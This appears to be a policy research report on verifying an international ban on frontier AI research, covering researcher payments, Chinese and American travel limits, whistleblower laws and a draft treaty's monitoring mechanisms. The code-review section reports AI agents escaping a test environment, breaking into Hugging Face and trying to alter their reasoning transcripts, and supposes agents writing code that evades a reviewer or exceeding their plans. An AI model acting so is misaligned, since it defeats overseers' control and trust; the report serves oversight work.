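At $1 million each a year, paying the 5,000 technical staff for two months would cost about as much as the International Science and Technology Center allocated in its first 16 years. Paying Soviet scientists was cheap because $20 a day was several times the local wage. AI researchers would already be able to afford food and rent, so a modest grant would mean little to them.

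A ban would lower the salaries the programme would have to match, because companies could no longer legally pay for the forbidden work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* expects investment to shrink and guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. The programme would compete mainly with other legal jobs, such as ordinary software work.

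The programme could not outbid a determined covert project, though. A state could offer 20 researchers $5 million each a year, or $100 million in total. The programme would not know which 20 the state would approach, so it would have to match the offer for all 5,000, which would cost $25 billion a year. Iran could have outbid the ISTC for a few scientists in the same way. Alessi and Lehman accept that "some people have their price" and describe the centre as a safety valve for the many who preferred to stay at home.

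### When the skill can be copied

Paying a researcher to leave removes a skill from a laboratory only if no other person or AI agent there has it. If the laboratory uses AI agents, the amount of effort it loses depends on how many agents each remaining researcher can direct. Suppose a covert project has 20 researchers who each use 5.7 agent-workdays a day, OpenAI's average in October 2026, and each agent-workday is worth 0.4 human workdays. The agents do the work of about 46 people, which brings the project's total effort to that of about 66. If the programme hires away ten researchers and the other ten take over their agents, effort falls to about 56, a loss of 15%. If the remaining ten can't supervise any more agents than before, effort falls by half, as it would in a project without AI.

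OpenAI's average had nearly doubled in about two months, so the smaller loss may become the more realistic one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* goes further and says that once models are good enough at AI research, a covert project will need only computing power. Moving the project's researchers to other work would then barely slow it.

Limiting who has models that can do AI research would be closer to keeping weapons scientists at home. The same paper proposes two measures. One is to prevent developers from making such models, for example by capping code at 5% of training data and requiring low scores on tests of AI research ability. The other is to stop existing models from spreading, through better security at AI companies and rules on publishing model weights. The closest precedent is from 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export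 controls, added hacking software to its control list.

The limit on development would come late. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting progress before AI can automate AI research, but Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026. Testing is also unreliable, because evaluators cannot yet determine the most a model can do. Limits on spreading models cannot recall weights a company has already published, and company security is unlikely to stop a well-resourced state from stealing unpublished ones.

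The theft of one model would also matter more than the departure of one scientist did. Suppose ten organisations hold a research-capable model and each has a 5% chance of having a copy stolen in any year. The chance of at least one theft within three years is 79%. If 5% of a country's weapons scientists left each year, 86% would still be there after three years, and each one who had left could work in only one place at a time. A thief could run as many copies of a stolen model as their chips allowed. If the agreement halted progress elsewhere, the stolen model would also remain nearly as capable as the best models for years.

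Against a highly automated project, limits on models would still be more useful than redirecting scientists, because models do most of the project's research. These limits would work best alongside chip controls, since anyone who steals a model needs unmonitored chips to run it. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so even a small hidden site could be useful.

### Goodwill, contact and informants

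Payment could make researchers less hostile to an agreement that ended their careers, and less tempted to evade it. In Ball and Gerber's survey, 61% of respondents said that Western grants and contracts had encouraged Russian scientists to do more work with non-military uses. Most also favoured controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad.

Regular contact would help monitors keep track of experienced people. If a covert project tried to recruit someone in the programme, that person would already know an official to tell. Former staff could also help monitors establish what existed when the agreement began, including which teams had automated their research and who had copies of the best models. That information would be most useful in the first year or two, before files moved and methods changed.

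The people of most concern, like the scientists at Russia's four military institutes, might never join such a program. Refusing would not be suspicious in itself, because an honest researcher with a well-paid legal job would have little reason to accept.

If contact is the main benefit, governments could pay 5,000 researchers for 20 days a year of verification or safety work instead of replacing their whole salaries. At $4,000 a day, equivalent to a salary of $1 million a year, this would cost $400 million annually instead of $5 billion. As in Russia, monitors would learn little about what the researchers did on their other working days.

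## Limits on AI researchers' travel and foreign contact since 2025

After 1991, Western governments paid weapons scientists to stay in their home countries. Since 2025, China has kept a growing number of its leading AI researchers in the country by controlling their travel, and the United States has tightened its visa rules. The two countries have no agreement limiting AI research, so these measures can't be evidence of cheating on one. But they do affect the contacts through which a verifier would learn about researchers' work.

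### China's move from advice to approval

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 February 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to The Standard's *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress. They also feared that Washington would have executives detained as bargaining chips, as they believed it had done with a Huawei executive arrested in Canada in 2018. GZERO Media (2025) noted that the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province and were not an official ban.

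People who travelled anyway had to declare their plans beforehand and submit a report when they returned, according to Table.Media's *Tech race* (2025). Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* adds that the report had to give details of their contacts. Having to account for every foreign contact gives researchers a good reason to make fewer of them.

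Around the same time, Osawa and Liu reported in *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* that executives at the AI company DeepSeek had restricted some research staff. NDTV, citing their report, said DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding key employees' passports so that they could not go abroad without approval. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, it was unclear whether the company or the state had ordered this.

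The clearest case of an exit ban involved Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. It moved from Beijing to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy it for $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Fortune (2026) notes that Beijing routinely does this to people it may investigate.

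In April the agency prohibited the sale in a one-line public statement, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The exit bans became known only because people with knowledge of the matter spoke to the Financial Times. By August China was planning to lift them, and Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore, according to 信報財經新聞's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reports that Manus became independent again under its founders on 1 September, after earlier shareholders bought it back from Meta. The founders were kept in China because of a business deal, but an observer who knew only that two AI founders had gone to Beijing and not come back might have suspected a secret project.

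According to a May 2026 Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies. Government agencies were now also telling some founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies to get approval before any trip abroad. Previously, some AI engineers had to report their trips but did not have to wait for permission. Officials chose people for their importance to the country, not just for their rank or employer.

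In late September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026) relays that the requirement was not a blanket ban and that nobody outside government knew how many families it covered. Officials planned to extend it to more people over time, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

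### What China's written rules allow

The evidence for these approvals comes from anonymous accounts, but China has also published a regulation on leaving and entering the country. Premier Li Qiang signed it in July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026).

Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, published in translation by Sinocism (2026), lets China's commerce ministry and other departments stop a citizen from leaving the country if the person has broken rules on exporting or importing technology in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Bans for other offences, such as crossing the border illegally, last between six months and three years, but the article sets no maximum for technology violations. Article 6 requires officials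 to give the person written reasons, but they need not tell the person anything if doing so could affect national security.

CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese trade-security body, concludes that Article 4 provides a clear legal basis for bans like the one on Manus's chief executive, but it doesn't explain the approval system. *841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026), a law firm's commentary, finds that the regulation creates no general duty to get permission before leaving. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator said the rules target illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers. A researcher may therefore need permission for a family holiday without having broken any rule, and a verifier who read only the published law would underestimate the restrictions.

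### American limits on visas, technology and conferences

American restrictions are easier to trace because most are public. In July 2026 the Trump administration limited student visas to four years (Chen, 2026, *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*). The change ends a policy from 1978 and also affects exchange visitors (China Daily, 2026, *White House tightens rules for visa holders*). Many American doctorates take longer than four years, so a foreign student may need further permission to finish one.

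The same rule limits most foreign journalists to 240 days and Chinese journalists to 90, according to The Irish Times' *US to tighten visa regulations for foreign journalists and students* (2026). This could matter to a verifier if Beijing retaliates against American reporters, because nearly everything outsiders know about China's unwritten travel limits comes from foreign news organisations.

Export law also restricts contact inside the United States, because American regulations have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. Published research is exempt, but a company may need a licence before showing some of its foreign employees unpublished work on a controlled technology. Companies also have their own security rules. OpenAI's August restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, for example, presumably reduced the number of employees who could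 describe that work.

A dispute over sanctions disrupted contact at conferences. In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, announced a policy that effectively barred papers from organisations under American sanctions, such as Huawei. The China Association for Science and Technology stopped funding attendance at the conference, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. NeurIPS apologised and reversed the policy within four days, saying it had meant to apply only a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. But The Wire China (2026) reports that the boycott continued and that some Chinese scientists refused to help review papers.

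*The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS, who expects elite researchers to keep crossing borders while students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs find it harder. Li said tacit knowledge would stop moving as a result. But China's newer restrictions also affect elite researchers. If students from the two countries spent fewer years studying together, each country would also have fewer people who know the other's scientists personally, as Rudolf Peierls knew Germany's physicists.

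### How the limits affect verification

The first loss is chance contact. Suppose 100 researchers each make two foreign trips a year and have five useful conversations with foreign colleagues on each trip, or 1,000 conversations in total. If the state lists the 20 most important researchers and stops nine in ten of their trips, the total falls by only 18%, to 820. A verifier who counted visitors at conferences would see little change, but conversations with the people who know most would fall by 90%, from 200 to 20.

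The limits would also make private interviews harder to arrange. A state that already requires approval for each trip could refuse interviews abroad, like those planned for Iraq's scientists, without a new rule. Or it could approve only people it trusts. If spouses and children need approval too, the state could let a researcher go and keep the family at home.

Defection becomes harder for the same reason, though Vladimir Pasechnik defected on an approved trip. Bloomberg's reporting also suggests that the Chinese limits may push ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers, before they are important enough for the list. Those engineers would know former colleagues and past projects, but probably not the most sensitive current work.

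Finally, the limits give scientists innocent reasons to miss conferences. A monitor might once have asked why a well-known researcher had stopped attending, but that researcher may now be waiting for a permit, unable to get a visa or taking part in a boycott. Even the researcher may not know the reason, since Article 6 lets officials withhold it. Absence is therefore losing value as evidence, as silence in journals already has.

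### Whether a new restriction is a warning sign

A new limit on AI researchers' travel could mean that a state is about to begin a covert project or only that it wants to protect its companies, since either aim would give it a reason to keep its experts at home. China tightened its limits after DeepSeek became famous and again after Meta tried to buy Manus, and trade rivalry explains both responses well.

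The table shows how much this matters, using illustrative rates for states bound by an agreement and a verifier who initially puts the chance of cheating at 10%.

| What the verifier sees | Cheating states that do it | Complying states that do it | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel approval for leading AI staff in general | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 12.5% |
| New limits on specialists in the banned research, soon after signing | 40% | 10% | 4 | 31% |
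| Refusal to let a named researcher attend a meeting that the agreement guarantees | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |

A general approval system is almost no evidence of cheating, because so many honest states would have one. Even the more specific limits in the second row could be innocent, since an honest state might most want to stop people who know how to do banned research from working for someone else.

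A verifier could improve this evidence by recording each country's restrictions before an agreement takes effect. Later changes would then be easier to notice, although unwritten rules would be hard to record. The parties could also promise to let researchers chosen by the other side attend regular technical meetings and bring their families. Refusing a trip would then break a commitment, so commercial secrecy would be a weaker excuse.

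A verifier might learn more from China's list of restricted people than from the restrictions themselves. Officials choose people by importance, so the list would show whom the state considers hard to replace. China doesn't publish it, but outsiders could guess some of the names by noticing which researchers at a company stay home while their colleagues travel. The state could hide the important names by restricting many more people, but this would further hurt recruitment.

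### Scientific contact as preparation for verification

In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories exchanged visits and worked together on methods for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. Both governments had to give permission, and the scientists needed a subject they could discuss without revealing weapon designs. The exchange ended amid American accusations that China had stolen nuclear secrets. The main lesson for AI is that rivals can begin technical contact, but a dispute over spying can stop it even if the joint work caused no leak.

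*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in November by Chinese, American and other researchers, draws on past cooperation to consider what the two countries could verify together. It examines how to turn broad goals, such as "we develop AI responsibly", into concrete claims that somebody can check, which might include "we tested this model before release". It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and calls for more research, testing and engagement with public authorities and industry.

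The paper also considers how the countries could develop verification tools that both trust. That work would need in-person contact, which travel limits reduce. Engineers could review shared code online, but each side would probably want its own specialists to handle a chip or sensor before relying on it. The best specialists may be on a restricted list because they understand frontier AI so well. Governments could exempt them, as they did the weapons scientists of the 1990s, if the work were narrow enough.

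Contact between officials has recently grown. The presidents' summit in May 2026 produced a plan for government talks on AI safety, though Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that worries about access, verification and security could disrupt them. *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed on 20 September to discuss a hotline for AI incidents. The agreement came five days after China's exit regulation took effect and about a week before the reports about researchers' families. A hotline lets officials warn each other about an incident, but they can pass on only what their own laboratories have told them.

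### Restricting fewer people

Research automation would make travel limits easier to maintain. Suppose a country has 5,000 researchers who know enough to reveal sensitive work, each with a spouse and one child. If everyone travels twice a year, officials have to decide on 30,000 trips. If AI agents take over most of the work and only 50 people still understand the whole programme, the number falls to 300. Officials could examine each of those trips closely, and the state could pay 50 people generously for the inconvenience. Companies would also have less trouble recruiting, because most new employees would never face the restrictions.

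Automation also gives a state less reason to use travel limits to protect technical skill, since an exit ban does not stop anyone from copying a model's weights. The few people whose travel is restricted would increasingly matter for what they know about the programme's purpose and plans, which is also what a verifier would most want to ask them about.

The other 4,950 researchers could travel freely, and the state could truthfully say that it restricts only 1% of its experts. Foreign colleagues could question these researchers at conferences, but could learn little from them about experiments that AI agents had run for the 50 restricted researchers.

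## Whistleblower channels for AI company staff

A researcher who cannot travel may still be able to report a violation from home. California and the European Union have set up reporting rules for AI company staff, and US senators have proposed a federal law. All three are designed for cases where the government receiving the report wants to stop the wrongdoing, but under a treaty, that government may be the one cheating.

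### The law in California, Washington and Brussels

| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal act | European AI Office's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Still in a Senate committee in June 2026 | Open since November 2025 |
| Who can report | Employees, but not contractors | People who work on AI | Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers |
| What they can report | Violations of law and, for some staff, catastrophic risks | AI security flaws and violations | Breaches of the EU's AI Act |
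| Who receives the report | State attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in the company | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer | The AI Office |

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. According to LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known examples in January 2026. Any employee of a covered company can report a violation of the law, but only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report a danger that breaks no law. The danger must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an AI system committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a system escaping control.

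A secret project to improve training methods might meet none of these conditions. Staff would be in a stronger legal position if Congress wrote a treaty's research ban into federal law, because they could then report the project as an ordinary violation.

The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, but SB 53 does not explicitly stop them from trying to identify who used it. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which LawAI considers too little to deter a company with revenue above $500 million. An employee can also sue for damages. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that legislators weakened every part of the bill to some degree before it passed.

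The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would offer stronger remedies. Employees who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, then sue in federal court if it did not act. They could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay, and companies could not make staff sign these rights away, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Senators from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025 and it went to committee the same day, but LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, lists no progress since then.

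The European tool lets people anonymously report in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Anonymity mattered especially in the tool's first eight months, because legal protection against retaliation was not due to start until 2 August 2026 (Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025)).

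All of these protections are weaker for classified work. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. American intelligence staff and contractors can take classified complaints to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. These bodies can handle secret evidence, but they are part of the same government that might be running a project the treaty forbids.

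China does not appear to have a similar law for AI insiders. Its 2023 rules on generative AI let users report unlawful services to the authorities, and its market regulators can pay insiders who expose serious violations. But Article 111 of China's criminal law punishes people who supply state secrets or intelligence to organisations abroad, with sentences of up to life imprisonment.

### When the report goes abroad

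Other countries also punish such disclosures severely. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's secret nuclear site at Dimona, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him from Italy, a court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he spent 18 years in prison. Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but membership would not have protected him. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that neither the treaty nor its inspection system shields informants from government retaliation.

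The agreement's draft text would protect employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report in good faith, along with relatives and close associates who are at risk. Confidentiality contracts could not bar anyone from reporting, and mistreating a whistleblower would violate the agreement. The parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, issue travel documents and arrange safe transit.

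A state that was already breaking the research ban might break these promises too, so asylum is the most important part of the design. There are American precedents for it. A 1949 law allowed the CIA to bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. But asylum helps only people who can leave their country, and travel limits like China's could stop whistleblowers or their families from leaving.

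### Meetings, declarations and rewards

A government that watches its researchers closely could also stop a report from getting out. Baker and colleagues warn that ordinary secure messaging does not help people whose computers are compromised or who are under video surveillance. They therefore propose regular meetings in a building that the verifier controls. All relevant staff would attend for the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something.

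Quarterly one-hour meetings with each of 5,000 technical staff would take 20,000 hours a year, or the time of about 12 full-time interviewers. The employer might leave out the people who know most or send impostors. To catch this, the verifier could check the attendees against publication records and test whether they have the knowledge their jobs require.

During a visit, staff could also check what their employer had told the verifier. Suppose a laboratory declares that 3,000 chips spent March running a customer service model. An engineer who used those chips for training would know this was false, even without knowing that the training was forbidden. In Baker and colleagues' version, a representative of each side supervises the computer but cannot see the screen, so the verifier learns no trade secrets from it and the employer does not learn which entries the engineer looked at.

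*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests a cheaper measure: having five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no restricted research is active or planned. This would not stop a highly competent cheater, but any employee who knew of such research and was asked to sign would have to refuse or lie.

The usual model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle the case, and the whistleblowers received $83 million, or 20%.

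An AI researcher who gave up 20 years of work at $1 million a year would need a $20 million reward just to replace the lost pay. At the SEC's percentages, a reward that size would require a penalty of between $67 million and $200 million. A court might impose such a penalty on a company, but a treaty body would struggle to collect one from a government, so the parties would need a separate reward fund. The draft agreement leaves rewards optional, partly because governments may see them as paying citizens to defect.

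### What AI company staff have disclosed

The disclosures that did most to prompt these laws concerned contracts. In May 2024 the news site Vox published OpenAI exit documents showing that departing staff could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a lasting promise not to criticise the company. Within days OpenAI apologised and told former staff that it would not enforce the terms. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes SB 53's protections as a response to concerns raised by staff at such companies.

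A Chinese case from July 2025 is closer to what a treaty verifier would face, because it concerned how a company had trained its models. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* describes an anonymous online post by someone who claimed to work at Huawei. According to the post, a Huawei team had repeatedly taken the weights of rivals' models, including Alibaba's Qwen, and presented the results as its own work. The poster had heard from colleagues that the team trained on "dirty data" to hide where the weights came from.

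The account was only a story, but outsiders could compare the models. A group called HonestAGI had already reported a correlation of 0.927 between the parameters of a Huawei model and those of a Qwen model, while similar models usually score no higher than 0.7. Huawei denied building on another company's model and said it had followed common practice in using open-source code. The account may not be independent evidence, because its author wrote it after the analysis appeared and could have shaped it to match. The comparison was possible only because both companies had published their weights, which a covert project would not do.

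### Fewer insiders, who may not know the method

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, studied whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 90% knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. The median organisation had about 38,000 employees. The sample contains only well-known cases in which somebody spoke up, so it cannot show how often people in the same position stayed silent.

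In a highly automated laboratory, only a few managers might understand the programme. A leak would then be less likely, but it would be more practical for a verifier to meet all of them regularly. If there were 50 such people, a one-hour interview with each of them every month would take 600 hours a year.

Other staff might see only results. Suppose a tester notices that a model's score on a difficult exam has risen from 40% to 70% in a week, although the laboratory has declared no new training run. The tester cannot tell whether the agents used a forbidden training method or made a permitted improvement to the way the laboratory prompts the model.

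The tester's report would still be useful if it included the model's name, the date and the location of the logs. Inspectors could ask for those logs, check them against hashes the laboratory submitted earlier and have specialists work out the method. They could also test the model themselves. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes such tests to look for unexplained gains in capability, but treats the results as grounds for further investigation rather than proof.

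### Evidence that would convince outsiders

Outsiders have good reason to doubt a dramatic report from an AI laboratory. AI companies often make bold claims about their own systems, and AI tools can produce convincing fake logs and emails in minutes. Even a genuine insider may mistake an impressive demonstration for a breakthrough.

False reports can also do great harm, and the hope of asylum can give people a reason to lie. An Iraqi chemical engineer known as Curveball, who was seeking asylum in Germany, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. American analysts relied largely on German summaries of his interviews, and Colin Powell used the story in his February 2003 speech to the Security Council. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made up the story.

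Rewards have a similar drawback. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a laboratory is cheating, and that insiders accuse 30% of cheating laboratories and 3% of honest ones. An accusation would raise the verifier's estimate to 53%. Now suppose a generous reward increases the accusation rates to 45% and 15%. The verifier would hear about more real violations, but each accusation would raise the estimate to only 25%.

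The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and rewarded 47 people. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how many succeed, so an AI whistleblower office would need enough staff to check them. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms a report.

The most convincing reports would contain details that a verifier could check without trusting the source. An insider might give a building's address and say how much power it uses. If outside measurements matched the description for 80% of true reports and 5% of false ones, a verifier who initially gave a report a 25% chance of being true would raise that to 84% after a match. Chip serial numbers, supplier invoices and the names of other witnesses would also help.

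Proving that a secret model is unusually capable would be harder. A verifier could give the insider problems that no public model can solve and see whether the insider returns with correct answers. Correct answers would be strong evidence of the model's capability, but not of a forbidden method. The test would also be dangerous for the insider, because the laboratory's logs could show who had asked the questions.

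### Fear of the technology itself

According to the draft agreement, the main reason to expect insiders to speak out is that people working on a secret project may themselves fear superintelligence. Many Soviet biological weapons scientists believed they were protecting their country. Patriotism would be less reassuring to a researcher who thinks an AI system could kill everyone, including their own family.

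Past cases give this argument some support. Beri and Baker found signs of moral motives in at least 87% of their cases. The prospect of money played a part in 27%, although few of the whistleblowers had access to a reward scheme. But at least 43% of the whistleblowers feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. They spoke up anyway, but others with the same doubts may have kept quiet.

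A covert project would also try to avoid hiring people frightened enough to report it. If 10% of qualified researchers were that frightened, a randomly chosen team of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one. If screening removed nine in ten of them from the candidate pool, the chance would fall to 20%. Some of those who remained might keep working because they were even more afraid that a rival country would build the system first.

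Screening works less well against people who change their minds later. A researcher who joined without worries might become frightened after seeing what the system could do. The researcher would have recent, first-hand evidence, but by then the verifier might have little time to act on it.

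## A draft treaty on AI research and the people it could still monitor

A treaty on AI research would need sources of information besides staff who decide to speak out. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to postpone superintelligence, published a full draft of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In June 2026 Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft, listed 28 ways to check or support its research limits in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Many of them depend on what researchers know, so they would lose value as AI took over the research. But people might still set goals, pay for chips and build data centres, and a treaty could require companies to leave certain decisions to people.

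### What the draft bans and who would check

The draft combines limits on chips with limits on research. It bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to keep them in a monitored facility. Better training methods would weaken these limits. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years, a run of 10^24 operations could achieve what would once have taken 2.7 × 10^25.

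The draft treaty would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, better AI chips and better ways to make them. Research on applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal if it did not advance general capabilities. A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would decide which restricted research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. It could move the boundary as the technology changed.

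Each state would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. Rivals would not have to trust each other's agencies, because the United States and China could themselves also interview researchers, track the jobs of people who used to do the restricted work, and place auditors in selected organisations.

If a state suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and until then officials from another state could search people and vehicles leaving the site. But each inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. As the draft stands, either of them could block an inspection on its own territory.

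### What the 28 mechanisms observe

Scher groups the mechanisms by target, such as covert projects or declared organisations. The table sorts them instead by what inspectors would observe.

| What inspectors would observe | Mechanisms | Examples | Effect of automating research |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | Interviews, whistleblowers, lie detection, sting operations, embedded auditors | Most lose value, because fewer people know the methods |
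| Records, including code, data and models | 9 | Code review, search warrants, research plans submitted in advance | Agents leave more to examine, but too much for people to read |
| Chips and what runs on them | 7 | Review of training runs, monitoring of prompts and answers, checks on chip factories | Most gain value, because agents need chips |

The categories overlap because auditors also read files and intelligence agencies also track money. Five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, support compliance but do not verify it.

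AI-run research would weaken interviews and lie detection most. Monitoring software on employees' computers would also show less, because it might record a researcher giving an agent a one-line instruction but miss the work the agent did on a server elsewhere. Whistleblowing and intelligence gathering would be less affected, because a supplier can still reveal a site and an agency can still trace payments for chips.

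Automation would also weaken the case for having companies submit research plans in advance. Scher values these plans partly because a company that submitted one and then did forbidden work could not easily call it an accident. If agents can go beyond the plan they were given, the company could make that claim more easily.

The chip mechanisms work best on large projects. A covert project might develop a method at a small secret site and then want to use a large legal data centre for the full training run. Inspectors who reviewed the code for every run on monitored chips could notice an unpublished method. Scher considers this code review especially valuable, although it would not detect a run on hidden chips.

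Inspectors could also have software scan models' prompts and responses to catch agents doing forbidden research. Users might disguise the work, and because running a model takes relatively few chips, the scanning would have to cover nearly all chips. When MIRI wrote the draft, it did not think existing models were obviously capable of advancing superintelligence much through their own work. Monitoring was easier then than it would be now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development.

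Small experiments are even harder to monitor. Scher cites a study that found developers had produced about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than 8 H100 equivalents. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100 equivalents outside a monitored facility, so a group could repeat that kind of work without having to declare its hardware.

### Automated code review

For declared organisations, Scher expects automated checks to work best, and lists AI-assisted code review first. An AI system would read a laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents. It would report only what mattered for compliance, such as a file containing a new training algorithm, so human inspectors would not see the laboratory's other secrets.

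Inspectors would have to make sure the laboratory put all its code through the review. They would also have to trust the reviewer, just as they would have to trust the "evaluations bot" that would examine models. Recent experience is discouraging. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the policy researcher Alan Chan as calling the AI tools that investigators used on the agents' records "super, super unreliable". Chan's colleague Sam Manning said the agents had tried to alter the transcripts of their own reasoning.

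Even a fairly weak reviewer could help if it checked every code change. Suppose a laboratory makes 50,000 changes a month, 30 of them for a hidden project. If the reviewer had a 10% chance of catching each of those 30, it would have a 96% chance of catching at least one. But if it also wrongly flagged one in 1,000 changes, inspectors would have to pick out about three real alarms from some 50 false ones. If the agents had learned to write code that the reviewer misses, it might catch none of the 30.

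### Tens of thousands of researchers, or only computing power

Estimates of how many people a treaty would need to watch differ because they count different groups. Scher gives a range from thousands, for the technical staff of frontier companies, to tens of millions, for all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies. He considers tens of thousands reasonable overall. The figure for technical staff comes from the draft agreement, which adds up the contributors listed for six models to get 2,708, then rounds up to about 5,000 because companies such as Anthropic and xAI publish too little detail to count.

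Far fewer people may be essential. David Luan, who ran an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports a guess by Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, that the people driving the biggest innovations may number only in the "double digits".

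A well-funded inspectorate could interview even the larger group. Two one-hour interviews a year with each of 30,000 researchers would take 60,000 hours, which is about 36 full-time interviewers' work. But Scher's estimate applies only while people still drive the research. He argues that once models are good enough at AI research, "only compute is needed". A covert project could then operate without hiring any of the 30,000 researchers, and inspectors could interview all of them without learning anything about it.

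That point had not arrived by August 2026, when Claude did none of Anthropic's research entirely on its own. The claim also covers only expertise. A project that needed no experts would still need somebody to start it, pay for it and supply it with chips and electricity.

### The jobs that would remain

The people who set a project's research goals know whether it is meant to break the treaty. At a declared laboratory, inspectors could identify them from research plans and ask them to explain their choices. A covert project would have few such people and would guard them closely. Automation may also leave them knowing less about the research before it replaces them. For example, a minister could order a more capable model without knowing how the AI agents would pursue that goal.

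People who approve large training runs know more specific facts, including each run's size, date, location and purpose. Under the draft, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need official approval, so inspectors would have documents to ask them about. A company could quite easily automate the job of approving runs by letting an AI system decide which ones to start, unless the treaty forbade it.

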